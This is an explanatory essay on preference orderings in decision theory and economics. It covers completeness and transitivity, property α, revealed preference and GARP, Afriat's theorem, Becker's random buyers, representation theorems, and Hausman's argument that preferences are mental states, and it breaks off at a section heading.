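# Stable and Constructed Preferences: What a Preference Ordering Means Beyond the Decision It Supports

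## What a preference ordering says beyond one choice

A preference compares the value of options from someone's point of view. Ana prefers curry to soup if curry is better from her point of view. A preference ordering combines such comparisons into one ranking, from most to least preferred, which should hold for every set of options the person might face. Economists use orderings to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off. Some moral philosophers identify a person's good with the satisfaction of her preferences. Psychologists measure preferences in experiments.

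A person's preference ordering may be a standing state that guides her choices, a summary of choices she would make anyway, or something that forms only because somebody asked. Much of this work treats it as the first. A single choice involves too little of the ordering to show which is true of her.

### Preference, indifference and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out the standard vocabulary, which rests on two relations. Strict preference, written A ≻ B, means that A is better than B for the agent. Indifference, A ~ B, means that the two are equal in value for her. She cannot strictly prefer A to B while also strictly preferring B to A or being indifferent between them. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means that A is at least as good as B for her, so it covers both strict preference and indifference.

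An ordering needs two more properties. Completeness requires that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. An agent who is indifferent meets this requirement because she has judged the options equally good, but completeness fails if she has no judgment, either because she hasn't thought about the matter or because she cannot compare the options. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

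The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap any stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer sells her C for A plus 10 cents, then B for C plus 10 cents, then A for B plus 10 cents. She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps regardless of her earlier trades. A collector who sees what is happening can stop trading and keep her money, even though her preferences are still cyclic.

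Transitivity of indifference has a different problem. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between them. Transitivity would then imply that she is indifferent between the first cup and the last, which she plainly isn't.

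A complete and transitive ranking can be represented by a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. With finitely many options, we can give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Curry ≻ soup ≻ salad then becomes 3, 2, 1. The numbers 100, 2, 1 would work equally well, because only their order matters. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asserts that some complete and transitive rankings of a finite set have no utility function. This appears to be a mistake, since the counting method works for every such ranking.) "Utility" here is only a numerical record of the ranking, though most economists used the word to mean pleasure before Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough. To learn *how much* more Ana likes curry, we need further evidence,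 usually from choices between gambles.

### Three dishes, twenty-four patterns

A single decision requires very little of a preference ordering. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who must pick one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to the rest doesn't need to rank the other four. If a canteen offers curry, soup and salad, Ana can order curry without considering whether she prefers soup to salad.

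Anyone who ascribes an ordering to Ana also makes claims about what she would choose from other menus, where a menu is the set of options available in one choice. If the curry has run out, for example, her menu is soup and salad. Three dishes make four menus with at least two options: the three pairs and the full set. She can pick either dish from a pair and any of the three from the full set, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice.

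Only 6 of the 24 patterns fit a strict ordering, meaning one without ties. She can choose from the three pairs in eight ways. Two of these are cycles, in which she chooses curry over soup, soup over salad and salad over curry, or the reverse of all three. No ordering fits a cycle, whichever of the three dishes she chooses from the full set, so this rules out 2 × 3 = 6 patterns. In each of the other six ways, she chooses one dish over both others, and an ordering requires her to choose that dish from the full set too. This rules out the other two choices from the full set, or 6 × 2 = 12 more patterns. Six patterns remain, one for each way of ranking the three dishes.

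The same result follows from a single condition, which economists call property α. It requires that an option the agent picks from a large menu also be her pick from any smaller menu that contains it. A pattern with one pick per menu fits an ordering if and only if it satisfies property α. Amartya Sen published this theorem in 1971, and Caliari and Petri (2024) use it in *Irrational Random Utility Models*.

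As the number of options grows, the patterns that fit an ordering soon become a very small share of all possible patterns. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022) calculate this share in *Bounded rationality is rare*. They count the possible patterns by multiplying together the sizes of all menus with at least two options.

| Options | Menus with a real choice | Possible patterns | Strict orderings | Share of patterns that fit |
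|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 26 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Saying that someone has a preference ordering is a strong claim, mostly because it implies what she would choose from menus nobody has seen her face. Suppose Ana chooses curry when offered curry, soup and salad, and chooses soup over salad when there is no curry. If she has a strict ordering, these two choices determine it, and she should pick curry from both remaining menus. A person choosing at random would match both predictions one time in four. With four dishes, three well-chosen observations determine the ordering and leave eight menus to predict, and a random chooser would match all eight predictions once in 864 tries. Experimenters seldom check all such predictions, and they extrapolate to the rest. *The number of boundedly rational choices on four elements*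 notes that they rarely observe people's behaviour on all possible menus, even with few options.

Sometimes the extrapolation fails for good reasons. Caliari and Petri retell a case from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book on game theory, in which a diner chooses chicken when the only alternative is steak, but chooses steak when the menu also includes frogs' legs, which he dislikes. He may reason that a kitchen that serves frogs' legs can be trusted to cook a steak. In another case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest, Erna, politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Both patterns of choice violate property α.

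One can preserve the ordering by redescribing the options, so that "the last apple" and "an apple, leaving an orange" count as different things. But if options are described differently in every menu, no option appears in two menus. Every pattern of choice then fits some ordering, and the ordering no longer predicts anything. Redescription helps only where there is some independent reason to think the agent cares about the difference, as there is with Erna.

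### Three readings of the same ranking

Suppose that a month of Ana's lunches fits curry ≻ soup ≻ salad without exception. What is this ranking a fact about?

The preference ordering may be an input to the decision. In that case, Ana came into the canteen already liking curry better than soup and soup better than salad, and this helped cause her to order the curry. People talk about preferences roughly this way in everyday life ("she had the curry because she prefers it").

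A preference ordering may only summarise what a person picks from each menu, with no claim about the cause. Habit, the smell from the kitchen or the length of the queues could produce the same month of lunches, and the summary would be just as accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many economists, though not all, interpret the preferences in their theories this way.

Or part of it may be a constructed preference, which Ana formed while being asked or while choosing, and which the form of the question helped to shape. Perhaps she had no ranking of soup and salad until a colleague asked which she liked better, and she thought of the cold weather and said soup. Had he asked what she would pay for each, she might have thought of the price of avocados and ranked salad higher. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, quotes a comparison by Amos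 Tversky and Richard Thaler with three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the last insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Tversky and Thaler thought the experimental evidence on preferences fit the last umpire's view best. The other two agree that there is a fact before the call and differ only about how faithfully they report it. None of the three represents the behavioural summary, which is more like a scorer who only records the calls.

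These readings can be true together. The preference for soup that Ana formed in the queue can cause her order at the counter five minutes later, so a preference may be constructed and then become an input to a decision. Whether a summary of her orders is correct doesn't depend on what caused them. Different parts of one ranking can also have different origins. Ana may have liked curry best for years but never compared the two dishes she always passes over. Her lower rankings seem the most likely to be constructed, because she has never had to use them to make a decision.

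### Four tests

Since the readings overlap, it helps to put separate questions to any proposed ordering.

One test of a preference ordering is whether it stays the same when the agent is asked in a different way. An elicitation is any procedure for getting an agent to show a preference. For example, Ana can choose between two dishes, name the most she would pay for each, or rate each out of ten. Procedure invariance requires equivalent elicitations to give the same ordering. Slovic pairs it with description invariance, which requires the same of equivalent descriptions of the options, and asks what follows if different procedures produce different orderings: "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?" A failure of procedure invariance is evidence against the idea that the ranking existed all along. It isn't conclusive, because one of the procedures may be a bad instrument,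 just as a broken thermometer can give a wrong reading when there is a temperature to measure.

One test of a preference ordering is whether it predicts choices that were not used to build it, such as those from the two unobserved lunch menus. If someone fits an ordering to all of Ana's past choices and never tries it on a new one, it remains untested in this way. A behavioural summary must pass this test to be useful for more than record-keeping.

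Only the decision-input reading requires that some state in the agent carry the ordering and cause the choice. More observations of the same kind won't show that such a state exists. One has to find the state, or change something that should matter only if the state exists and see whether the choices change too.

An agent may not endorse the ordering she acts on, or may have reason not to follow it. Ana may choose curry every day and wish she wanted salad. She may also have a medical reason to eat salad that she has never acknowledged. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) proposes replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. Ana's metaranking might place an ordering with salad on top above the one she acts on.

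Sen complained that economic theorists often give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He thought that a person with no use for the distinctions between these things "must be a bit of a fool".

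An ordering can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose Ana says that she ranks salad first, soup second and curry last, but orders curry at the counter. She endorses her stated ordering and gives it consistently when she makes hypothetical choices, names prices and fills in rating scales, yet it is useless for predicting what she eats. An ordering with curry on top does predict her lunches, and if it comes from a real and stable craving, it could pass the tests of prediction and cause. But she doesn't endorse that ordering, and it shows only at the counter.

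Now suppose she has no settled preference between soup and salad. A card on the counter describes the soup at length, and she forms a preference for soup on the spot. That preference does cause her to order the soup, but with a different card she would have formed a different preference and ordered salad. Her preference ordering therefore doesn't hold when the wording changes, and it would be a poor guide to what she will choose tomorrow.

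An ordering that predicts a person's choices can also fail to measure her welfare. If Ana regularly leaves the last portion of curry for a colleague, an ordering that predicts her behaviour has to include her consideration for him, so it no longer measures how well her lunches go for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, because people choose out of concern for others, for justice and for tradition as well as for themselves, it does not seem possible to tie preference closely to both welfare and choice.

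The hardest thing for an outside observer to tell is whether an ordering causes a person's choices or only predicts them. Suppose a canteen always lays out curry, soup and salad from left to right, and Ana always takes the leftmost available dish. Her picks satisfy property α on every menu. She has no internal ranking of the dishes, but an observer who infers curry ≻ soup ≻ salad will predict her lunches correctly until the cook rearranges the counter.

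Caliari and Petri prove something similar for groups. Suppose half of a population ranks chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs last, while the other half ranks steak first and chicken second. Chicken and steak each get half the orders, with or without frogs' legs on the menu, and nobody ever orders frogs' legs. A second population could produce the same totals even though none of its members has an ordering over the three dishes. Half of them would behave like Luce and Raiffa's diner, and the other half would do the opposite, choosing steak over chicken when only those two are offered and switching to chicken when frogs' legs are added. This result depends on the even split. If the first population had split 51 to 49, at least 2 per cent of any population with the same totals would have to be choosing by the majority's ranking. The two populations also look the same only in pooled data,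 since following any one member of the second from menu to menu would reveal the switch.

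## Preference as a summary of choices

An observer can use a ranking of dishes to predict Ana's lunches even if she just takes whichever dish stands furthest left. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behaviour on summaries of this kind. Economists had already given up measuring pleasure, and Samuelson thought that without it "utility" explained nothing. If the only evidence that a buyer gets more utility from tea is that she buys tea, then explaining the purchase by its utility is circular. He wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). To say that someone prefers A to B would then mean that she chooses A when she could have B, and would imply nothing about her mind.

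Samuelson meant his theory to keep everything useful in the old one. Stanley Wong, who wrote a book about the theory, quotes his claim that it "included all the elements of the previous analysis". By 1950 economists had shown that it was equivalent to utility theory, and Samuelson took this as a vindication. That is odd, since a theory equivalent to utility theory hasn't obviously got rid of utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him in defining preference by choice, and he may have changed his own mind later. But the mathematics that developed from his proposal is still the best guide to what a summary of choices can and can't do.

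### The weak and generalised axioms

Samuelson's evidence consists of purchases at known prices. A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods she can afford. If she buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, economists say x is *revealed preferred* to y. If y costs less, x is *strictly* revealed preferred to y. She could then have bought y and had money left over for a little more of everything, so if she always wants more, she can't have been indifferent between x and y.

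The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids reversals between two bundles. The cost of bundle x at prices p is p·x. If a shopper buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices q, and she could have afforded y the first time (p·y ≤ p·x), then x must have been too expensive the second time (q·x > q·y).

Suppose a shop sells rice and beans by the kilo. One week rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and a buyer takes 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans for 1 + 8 = 9. He could have bought 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans for 4 + 2 = 6. The next week rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, and he buys 4 kilos of rice and 1 of beans for 8 + 1 = 9, though his first bundle would have cost 2 + 4 = 6. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so no preference ordering in which more is better fits both purchases.

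He may have had a good reason. If he takes a high price as a sign of quality, he will mostly buy whichever food is more expensive that week. The axiom assumes that his ranking of bundles doesn't depend on their prices.

With three goods, a buyer can satisfy the weak axiom and still make choices that rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. In this example, the shop also sells lentils, and each week the buyer buys a kilo each of two of the three foods. The table gives the cost of each pair.

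| Prices of rice, beans, lentils | Rice and lentils | Rice and beans | Beans and lentils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: 1, 2, 3 | 4 (bought) | 3 | 5 |
| Week 2: 3, 1, 2 | 5 | 4 (bought) | 3 |
| Week 3: 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 (bought) |

No two of the weeks conflict. For example, in week 1 he buys rice and lentils although rice and beans are cheaper, and in week 2 he buys rice and beans when rice and lentils cost more than he spends. All three weeks together conflict because they reveal a preference for rice and lentils over rice and beans, rice and beans over beans and lentils, and beans and lentils over rice and lentils.

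The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any sequence of purchases in which each bundle is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Because a violation requires this strict preference, the axiom allows ties between bundles.

### Measuring the size of a violation

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that real purchase records often violate GARP. Some violations are trivial, as when a shopper overlooks a saving of one per cent rather than one of half. The economist Sydney Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far the test must be relaxed for the data to pass. For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y would have cost at most the fraction e of what the buyer spent on x. The index is the highest e at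 which no violation is left.

The rice-and-beans buyer spent 9 each time, and the other bundle cost 6. If e is above 2/3, then 9e is more than 6, so each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. At e = 2/3, 9e is exactly 6, so the bundles are revealed preferred to each other but not strictly. This is a tie, which does not violate GARP, so his index is 2/3. For the buyer of lentils, who spent 4 each week when a lower-ranked pair cost 3, the same reasoning gives 3/4.

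Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the shortfall from 1 as the share of income a consumer may "waste" at each purchase. On this reading, the first buyer wastes up to 3 of his 9. But he can waste money only relative to some preference ordering he is trying to satisfy. If he judges quality by price, he may have got what he wanted both times.

Varian applied such measures to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens for work and spent them on cigarettes, candy, clothes and the like. For seven weeks the experimenters doubled or halved the prices of various groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, one with an index of 0.81 and the other eight with 0.91 or more. Of the 266 bundles (38 patients over seven weeks; Varian's text has 256, apparently a slip), only 14 needed any relaxation. He concluded that the patients came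 very close to satisfying GARP and that this was evidence for the standard model of the consumer.

The strength of this evidence depends on how easily a buyer with no preference ordering would have passed the test. Suppose someone spends 9 on rice and beans each week by picking a point at random from the budget line, which contains all the bundles that use up the money. He violates GARP only if he buys less than 3 of a possible 9 kilos of rice in the first week and less than 3 of a possible 9 kilos of beans in the second. Each has a probability of one third, so he violates GARP one time in nine and passes the other eight.

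The test is harder to pass with more data. If a random buyer visits the shop ten times at each set of prices, his chance of passing falls to about 3 per cent. Varian's patients faced prices that varied by a factor of four, which probably made their test more demanding than two visits to a shop, but Varian doesn't report how random buyers would have done.

### What Afriat's theorem proves

Afriat's best-known result, from 1967, concerns data that pass. Take a finite list of purchases, with positive prices and with quantities that can be any non-negative number. A preference relation or utility function *fits* the data if every purchased bundle is at least as good, according to it, as every bundle the buyer could have afforded at the time. As Dziewulski and colleagues state the theorem, the following are equivalent:

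1. Some complete and transitive preference relation fits the data and is locally non-satiated, which means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is a better one.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ, one of each for every purchase t, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for all purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the data.

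The theorem requires non-satiation because without it no record of purchases could be ruled out. A buyer who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything, so a utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits every possible record.

The third statement supplies a recipe for the utility function in the fourth. For any bundle x, calculate uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) for each purchase and take the smallest result. Suppose a second buyer takes 5 kilos of rice and 2 of beans when rice costs 1 and beans cost 2, and takes 2 of rice and 5 of beans when the prices swap. She spends 9 both times, and the other bundle would have cost 12. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities. For r kilos of rice and b of beans, the recipe then gives

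U(r, b) = min(r + 2b − 9, 2r + b − 9).

At the first week's prices, every bundle she can afford makes the first term zero or less, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 0. The bundle she bought has a utility of 0. The same is true for the second week.

Nothing in her purchases required both λ's to be 1, however. If the second is 2, we get

V(r, b) = min(r + 2b − 9, 2(2r + b − 9)),

which fits just as well. Now compare 3 kilos of rice and 4 of beans with 4 of rice and 3 of beans. U gives both bundles a utility of 1, while V gives the first 2 and the second 1. Her purchases don't settle which of these rankings is hers, or whether she has either.

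Afriat proved that if a buyer's purchases satisfy GARP, at least one well-behaved utility function fits them. It doesn't follow that she consulted that function, or that anything like it exists in her head. For example, suppose a buyer has a ranking that isn't concave (roughly, she likes extremes better than mixtures). By the equivalence of the first and fourth statements, her purchases will still fit some concave function, even though that function doesn't represent her ranking.

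Satisfying GARP doesn't make a choice sensible either. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example that amounts to betting on a fair coin. A ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a ticket that pays 1 on tails costs 1. A gambler spends 2 on one heads ticket, though two tails tickets would have given him the same chance of winning twice as much for the same money. A single purchase can't violate GARP, so his choice maximizes some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. To rule out this choice, an economist must also require that the utility function reflect the odds.

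### Buyers who choose at random

Afriat's theorem concerns one buyer's record, but economists more often see a market's total sales. Gary Becker showed in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that these totals can look orderly even when the buyers don't have preference orderings. He imagined consumers who pick any point on their budget line with equal probability. Krstic and Krstic explain in *Rational Choice Theory And Random Behaviour* that such consumers on average buy the bundle at the midpoint of the line.

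With a budget of 9 and rice at a price of 1, the midpoint contains 4.5 kilos of rice. If the price doubles to 2, the most anyone can buy falls from 9 kilos to 4.5, and the midpoint falls to 2.25 kilos. At a price of 4, the midpoint is 1.125 kilos. Average demand therefore falls as the price rises, as the law of demand states. This happens even though nobody in the model cares about the price, because a higher price removes the bundles with the most rice from everybody's menu.

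The even spread along the line isn't essential. Peck (2006) lets a random number between 0 and 1, with any average, fix each buyer's point on the line. If that number is the share of the budget spent on rice, average demand is the average share times the budget, divided by the price of rice, so it too falls whenever the price rises. Becker also found that market demand could slope downwards when consumers try, from inertia, to keep buying whatever they bought before.

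A utility function can describe the average purchases of Becker's uniform random buyers. Someone who wants to maximize r × b will always spend half her budget on rice and half on beans, as the random buyers do on average. An economist who sees only the shop's average sales per customer could fit this function to them perfectly and find no violation of GARP at any prices, even though none of the customers has the ordering it represents.

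*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how economists have used Becker's model of random behavior to assess rational choice theory and to support "as if" arguments for it. An as-if argument grants that people may not maximise utility, but holds that economists may treat them as if they did as long as the predictions are correct. Becker's result partly supports this argument, because it shows that demand can fall as prices rise even if buyers don't maximise utility. For the same reason, this fall in demand is not evidence that buyers maximise anything. Testing for a preference ordering requires data on which random and maximising buyers would differ, such as repeated purchases by the same person.

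Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, reports Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not really got rid of rationality, because his model assumes consumers who take prices as given. That may be a serious problem for a theory of how markets work, where somebody has to set and change the prices. It matters less here, because a buyer can accept the price on the label and stay within his budget without having any ranking of what he could buy.

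### Choosing as if by expected utility

The as-if reading extends to choices under uncertainty. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved the best-known of several *representation theorems*. If an agent's preferences between uncertain options satisfy certain axioms, including transitivity, then there are a probability function and a utility function such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Her preferences alone therefore seem to be enough to work out both what she believes and how much she wants things.

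Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser without being one. They compare this to their local bank machine, which can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic but obviously isn't one.

They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. He now believes a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he very much wants her in danger, yet he still prefers, and acts on, the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before the blow, but they no longer describe his mind. Perhaps nobody could be in such a state,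 but ruling it out requires a psychological law connecting desires to preferences, and the theorem doesn't contain one.

The representation that the theorems yield is usually described as *unique*, but this holds only if we already assume that the agent combines beliefs and desires by the expected-utility rule. Under that assumption, there is one probability function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero point and its unit. Suppose instead that Ana's degree of belief in an event is always the square of the probability that the theorem assigns to it. If the theorem assigns rain a probability of one half, she believes in rain to degree 0.25 and in no rain to degree 0.25. These add up to a half, so they aren't probabilities. But if she also takes the square root of each belief before weighting the outcomes by it, she will make every choice that an expected-utility maximiser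 would make. Lyle Zynda used rival representations of this general kind in 2000 to argue that the theorems alone can't establish that people's degrees of belief are probabilities. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that a probability function constructed from preferences need not match anyone's actual degrees of belief.

Even with the expected-utility rule, uniqueness depends on a further assumption. Suppose Ana is indifferent between winning £1 if it rains and winning £2 if it stays dry. She may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or she may think the chances are even but value a pound twice as much in the rain because she would need a taxi. The standard theorems rest on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility whatever the weather, which rules out the second explanation. Meacham and Weisberg observe that real people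 arguably don't satisfy this assumption.

Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence suggests that the representation does not in fact describe us. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. A theorist can accommodate these choices by adding the pleasure of a bargain to the utility function. But if every such impulse is included, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out" and is no longer what we had in mind when we asked what people want.

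The alternative is to define utility as whatever the theorem assigns. People who violate the axioms then have no utilities. Those who satisfy the axioms maximise expected utility by definition, so advising them to do so is pointless.

These are strong objections to anyone who hopes to learn from the theorems what belief and desire are. Someone who wants only a summary of behaviour can accept nearly all of them, since she never claimed that the numbers describe a mind. But she can't then say that Ana took the umbrella *because* it had the higher expected utility, as that would just repeat that Ana took it. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, hold that positive economic theory should provide understanding as well as predictions, and a bare summary of choices provides little understanding.

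### The case for leaving out the mind

*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known recent defence of treating preference as a summary of choices. It was a response to economists who had started to use psychology and brain scans. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that economics and psychology address different questions and use different evidence. In their view, an economic model with a utility function describes what people choose and makes no claim about how the brain arrives at the choice. No discovery about the brain can therefore refute the model, and a model that predicts choices well is no worse if the process behind them is messy.

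Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists can draw on psychology, but they object to treating a psychological finding as a test of an economic model. A 2015 blog post, *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on*, quotes their remark that economists commonly use psychological insights as inspiration for their models.

A critic writing for Econlib (2006) accepts that results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about totally different things, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he objects that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to treating economics as separate by definition. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes a different objection, that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

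The defence seems right that a brain scan can't show a utility function to be false if the function only summarises choices. It is less convincing about evidence. Suppose one economist thinks that Ana ranks the dishes and another thinks that she takes whichever is leftmost. Until the cook rearranges the counter, her choices can't show which of them is right, but watching where she looks, or asking her, might. Gul and Pesendorfer could rightly answer that only her first lunch after the change will decide the matter, but the economists have to make their predictions before then. So even someone who cares only about choices has a reason to learn what produces them.

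### The last apple and the cost of redescribing it

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) challenges an assumption we have made so far, that we can tell when two choices conflict. Unlike two statements, two choices can't contradict each other by themselves. Whether they are inconsistent depends on what the chooser is trying to do. Erna, the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, appears to prefer nothing to an apple, but when there is also an orange, she appears to prefer an apple to nothing. Her choices no longer seem to conflict once we know that she wants an apple but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

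Sen also describes someone who accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea when the alternative is going home. Had the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, the guest would have gone home. The guest learns something about the host from the longer menu, much as a diner learns something about the kitchen from seeing frogs' legs on a menu. The orange changes what Erna would be doing by taking an apple, but it teaches her nothing about apples. Both people are being sensible, but an observer who sees only their choices can't distinguish this from confusion.

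The usual reply is to redescribe the options, so that the last apple counts as a different thing from an apple with an orange left over. The philosopher John Broome gives an example in which this removes even a cycle. Maurice prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would go mountaineering rather than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. The cycle disappears if we count staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering as different options.

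The problem, again, is that if every option counts as a different thing in every menu, any behaviour fits some ordering. We can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks and 0 to everything she passes over. An ordering then fits even the choices of the man whose purchases of rice and beans seemed inconsistent, and those of the stamp collector who paid 30 cents to end up where she started.

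A more modest redescription of the options also lets a preference ordering fit more patterns of choice, and in Erna's case we can calculate how many. Suppose a bowl may contain an apple, an orange and a pear, at most one of each, and she may always take nothing. There are three possible bowls with one fruit, three with two and one with all three, so she has 2³ × 3³ × 4 = 864 possible patterns of choice. If she ranks the three fruits and "nothing" strictly, and the other contents of the bowl don't matter, only 16 of these patterns are possible. If she may also feel differently about a fruit when it is the last one in the bowl, 80 are possible. If she may feel differently about each fruit in each bowl, all 864 are possible.

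The claim that Erna minds taking the last fruit therefore still rules out more than nine tenths of what she might do. For instance, it implies that if she picks the apple from the full bowl, she will also pick it from a bowl with just an apple and a pear. The last step, from 80 to 864, removes all such predictions.

Broome would let us redescribe two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice and bad manners presumably qualify, but a mere difference in the menu doesn't. This makes the theory depend on a view about what people have reason to care about. Followers of David Hume can't use it, because they think reason doesn't determine what ends we should have. James Dreier, who defends decision theory as part of a Humean account of practical rationality, takes up the problem in *Rational Preference* (1996). A Humean would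 naturally distinguish options by the agent's own concerns, so that the last apple is a different option for Erna because she minds taking it. We then need to find out what she minds. Her choices from other bowls will help, but we knew which choices to compare because we were familiar with table manners.

Redescribing the options to accommodate Erna's manners also means that her ordering must include some preferences that no choice of hers could reveal. A complete ordering has to rank every pair of options, including taking an apple that is the last fruit against taking an apple and leaving an orange. No bowl can offer her both, because it either has an orange in it or it doesn't. If she could take an apple from either of two bowls, neither apple would be the last fruit on the table.

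## Preference as a mental state that explains choices

If Erna's ordering ranks pairs of options that no bowl of fruit could offer her, then it can't consist only of what she takes from bowls. Most people outside economics think of a preference as something in Erna's mind that helps to explain why she leaves the apple. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended a version of this view for more than twenty years. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argued that the concept of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. His main reason is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences.

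### Romeo's false belief

Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who would rather live with Juliet than die. Romeo finds her drugged in the tomb, believes she is dead and drinks poison. Juliet is alive, so he could have a life with her, but he chooses death. Defining a preference for A over B as simply choosing A when one could have B therefore wrongly implies that Romeo prefers death to life with Juliet.

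We can set out the argument in steps:

1. If a preference were nothing more than a choice, two people who made the same choice from the same menu would have the same preference.
2. People choose according to what they believe about their options, and they may be wrong.
3. So two people with different beliefs can make the same choice from the same menu and yet have opposite preferences.
4. A choice therefore doesn't settle what someone prefers unless we also know what he believes.
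5. We can't work out what he believes from his choices unless we already know something about what he prefers.

Hausman concludes that economists can't define preference by choice. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), a chapter of his book on preference, he describes preferences as subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, gives another example, in which two people make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony likes Vesuvio better but believes it is closed tonight.

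The fifth step rules out the obvious fix of counting only choices made with true beliefs. If Tony walks past Vesuvio without trying the door, he may think it is closed or dislike the pizza. Even if he says it is closed, this is evidence of his belief only if we assume he wants to tell the truth.

Sometimes we can infer a preference only by assuming that the chooser is making a mistake. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) imagine a man who has seen a coin land heads six times in a row. He chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he reverses the choice. If he commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks a run of heads makes tails more likely, then he prefers blueberries, because he attaches them to the result he thinks is more likely. If he instead enjoys betting on a change, we cannot infer from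 his choices which berries he prefers.

The fifth step needs some qualification. Savage's theorem derives an agent's beliefs and utilities together, so we don't always have to know one before the other. But the derivation assumes that she understands the gambles as we do. It would fail for Romeo, just as Samuelson's definition does, because he was wrong about what his options were.

### Outcomes that nobody chooses between

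Hausman also has an argument that preferences aren't choices which doesn't depend on mistakes. Suppose Ana decides whether she and a colleague will eat in the canteen or at a café, and the colleague then picks the table. Ana isn't sure which one he will pick. To predict where she will go, we need to know how much she minds sitting by the kitchen door, yet she never chooses a table. Game theory is full of such cases, because it assigns each player a utility for every outcome, including outcomes that only the other player can choose between. If preferences were choices, a player would have no preferences between those outcomes, and economists couldn't describe the game.

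Elections are similar. A voter chooses how to vote but not who wins, and her vote makes sense only given whom she wants to win. Her past vote between two candidates helps predict her vote between two new ones only because it is evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities.

These examples also let Hausman answer the charge that explaining a choice by a preference is circular. "She chose the café because she preferred it" is empty, but "She chose the café because she hates sitting by the kitchen and thought he would pick that table" explains her preference for an action by her beliefs and her preferences about its consequences.

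### Total comparative evaluations

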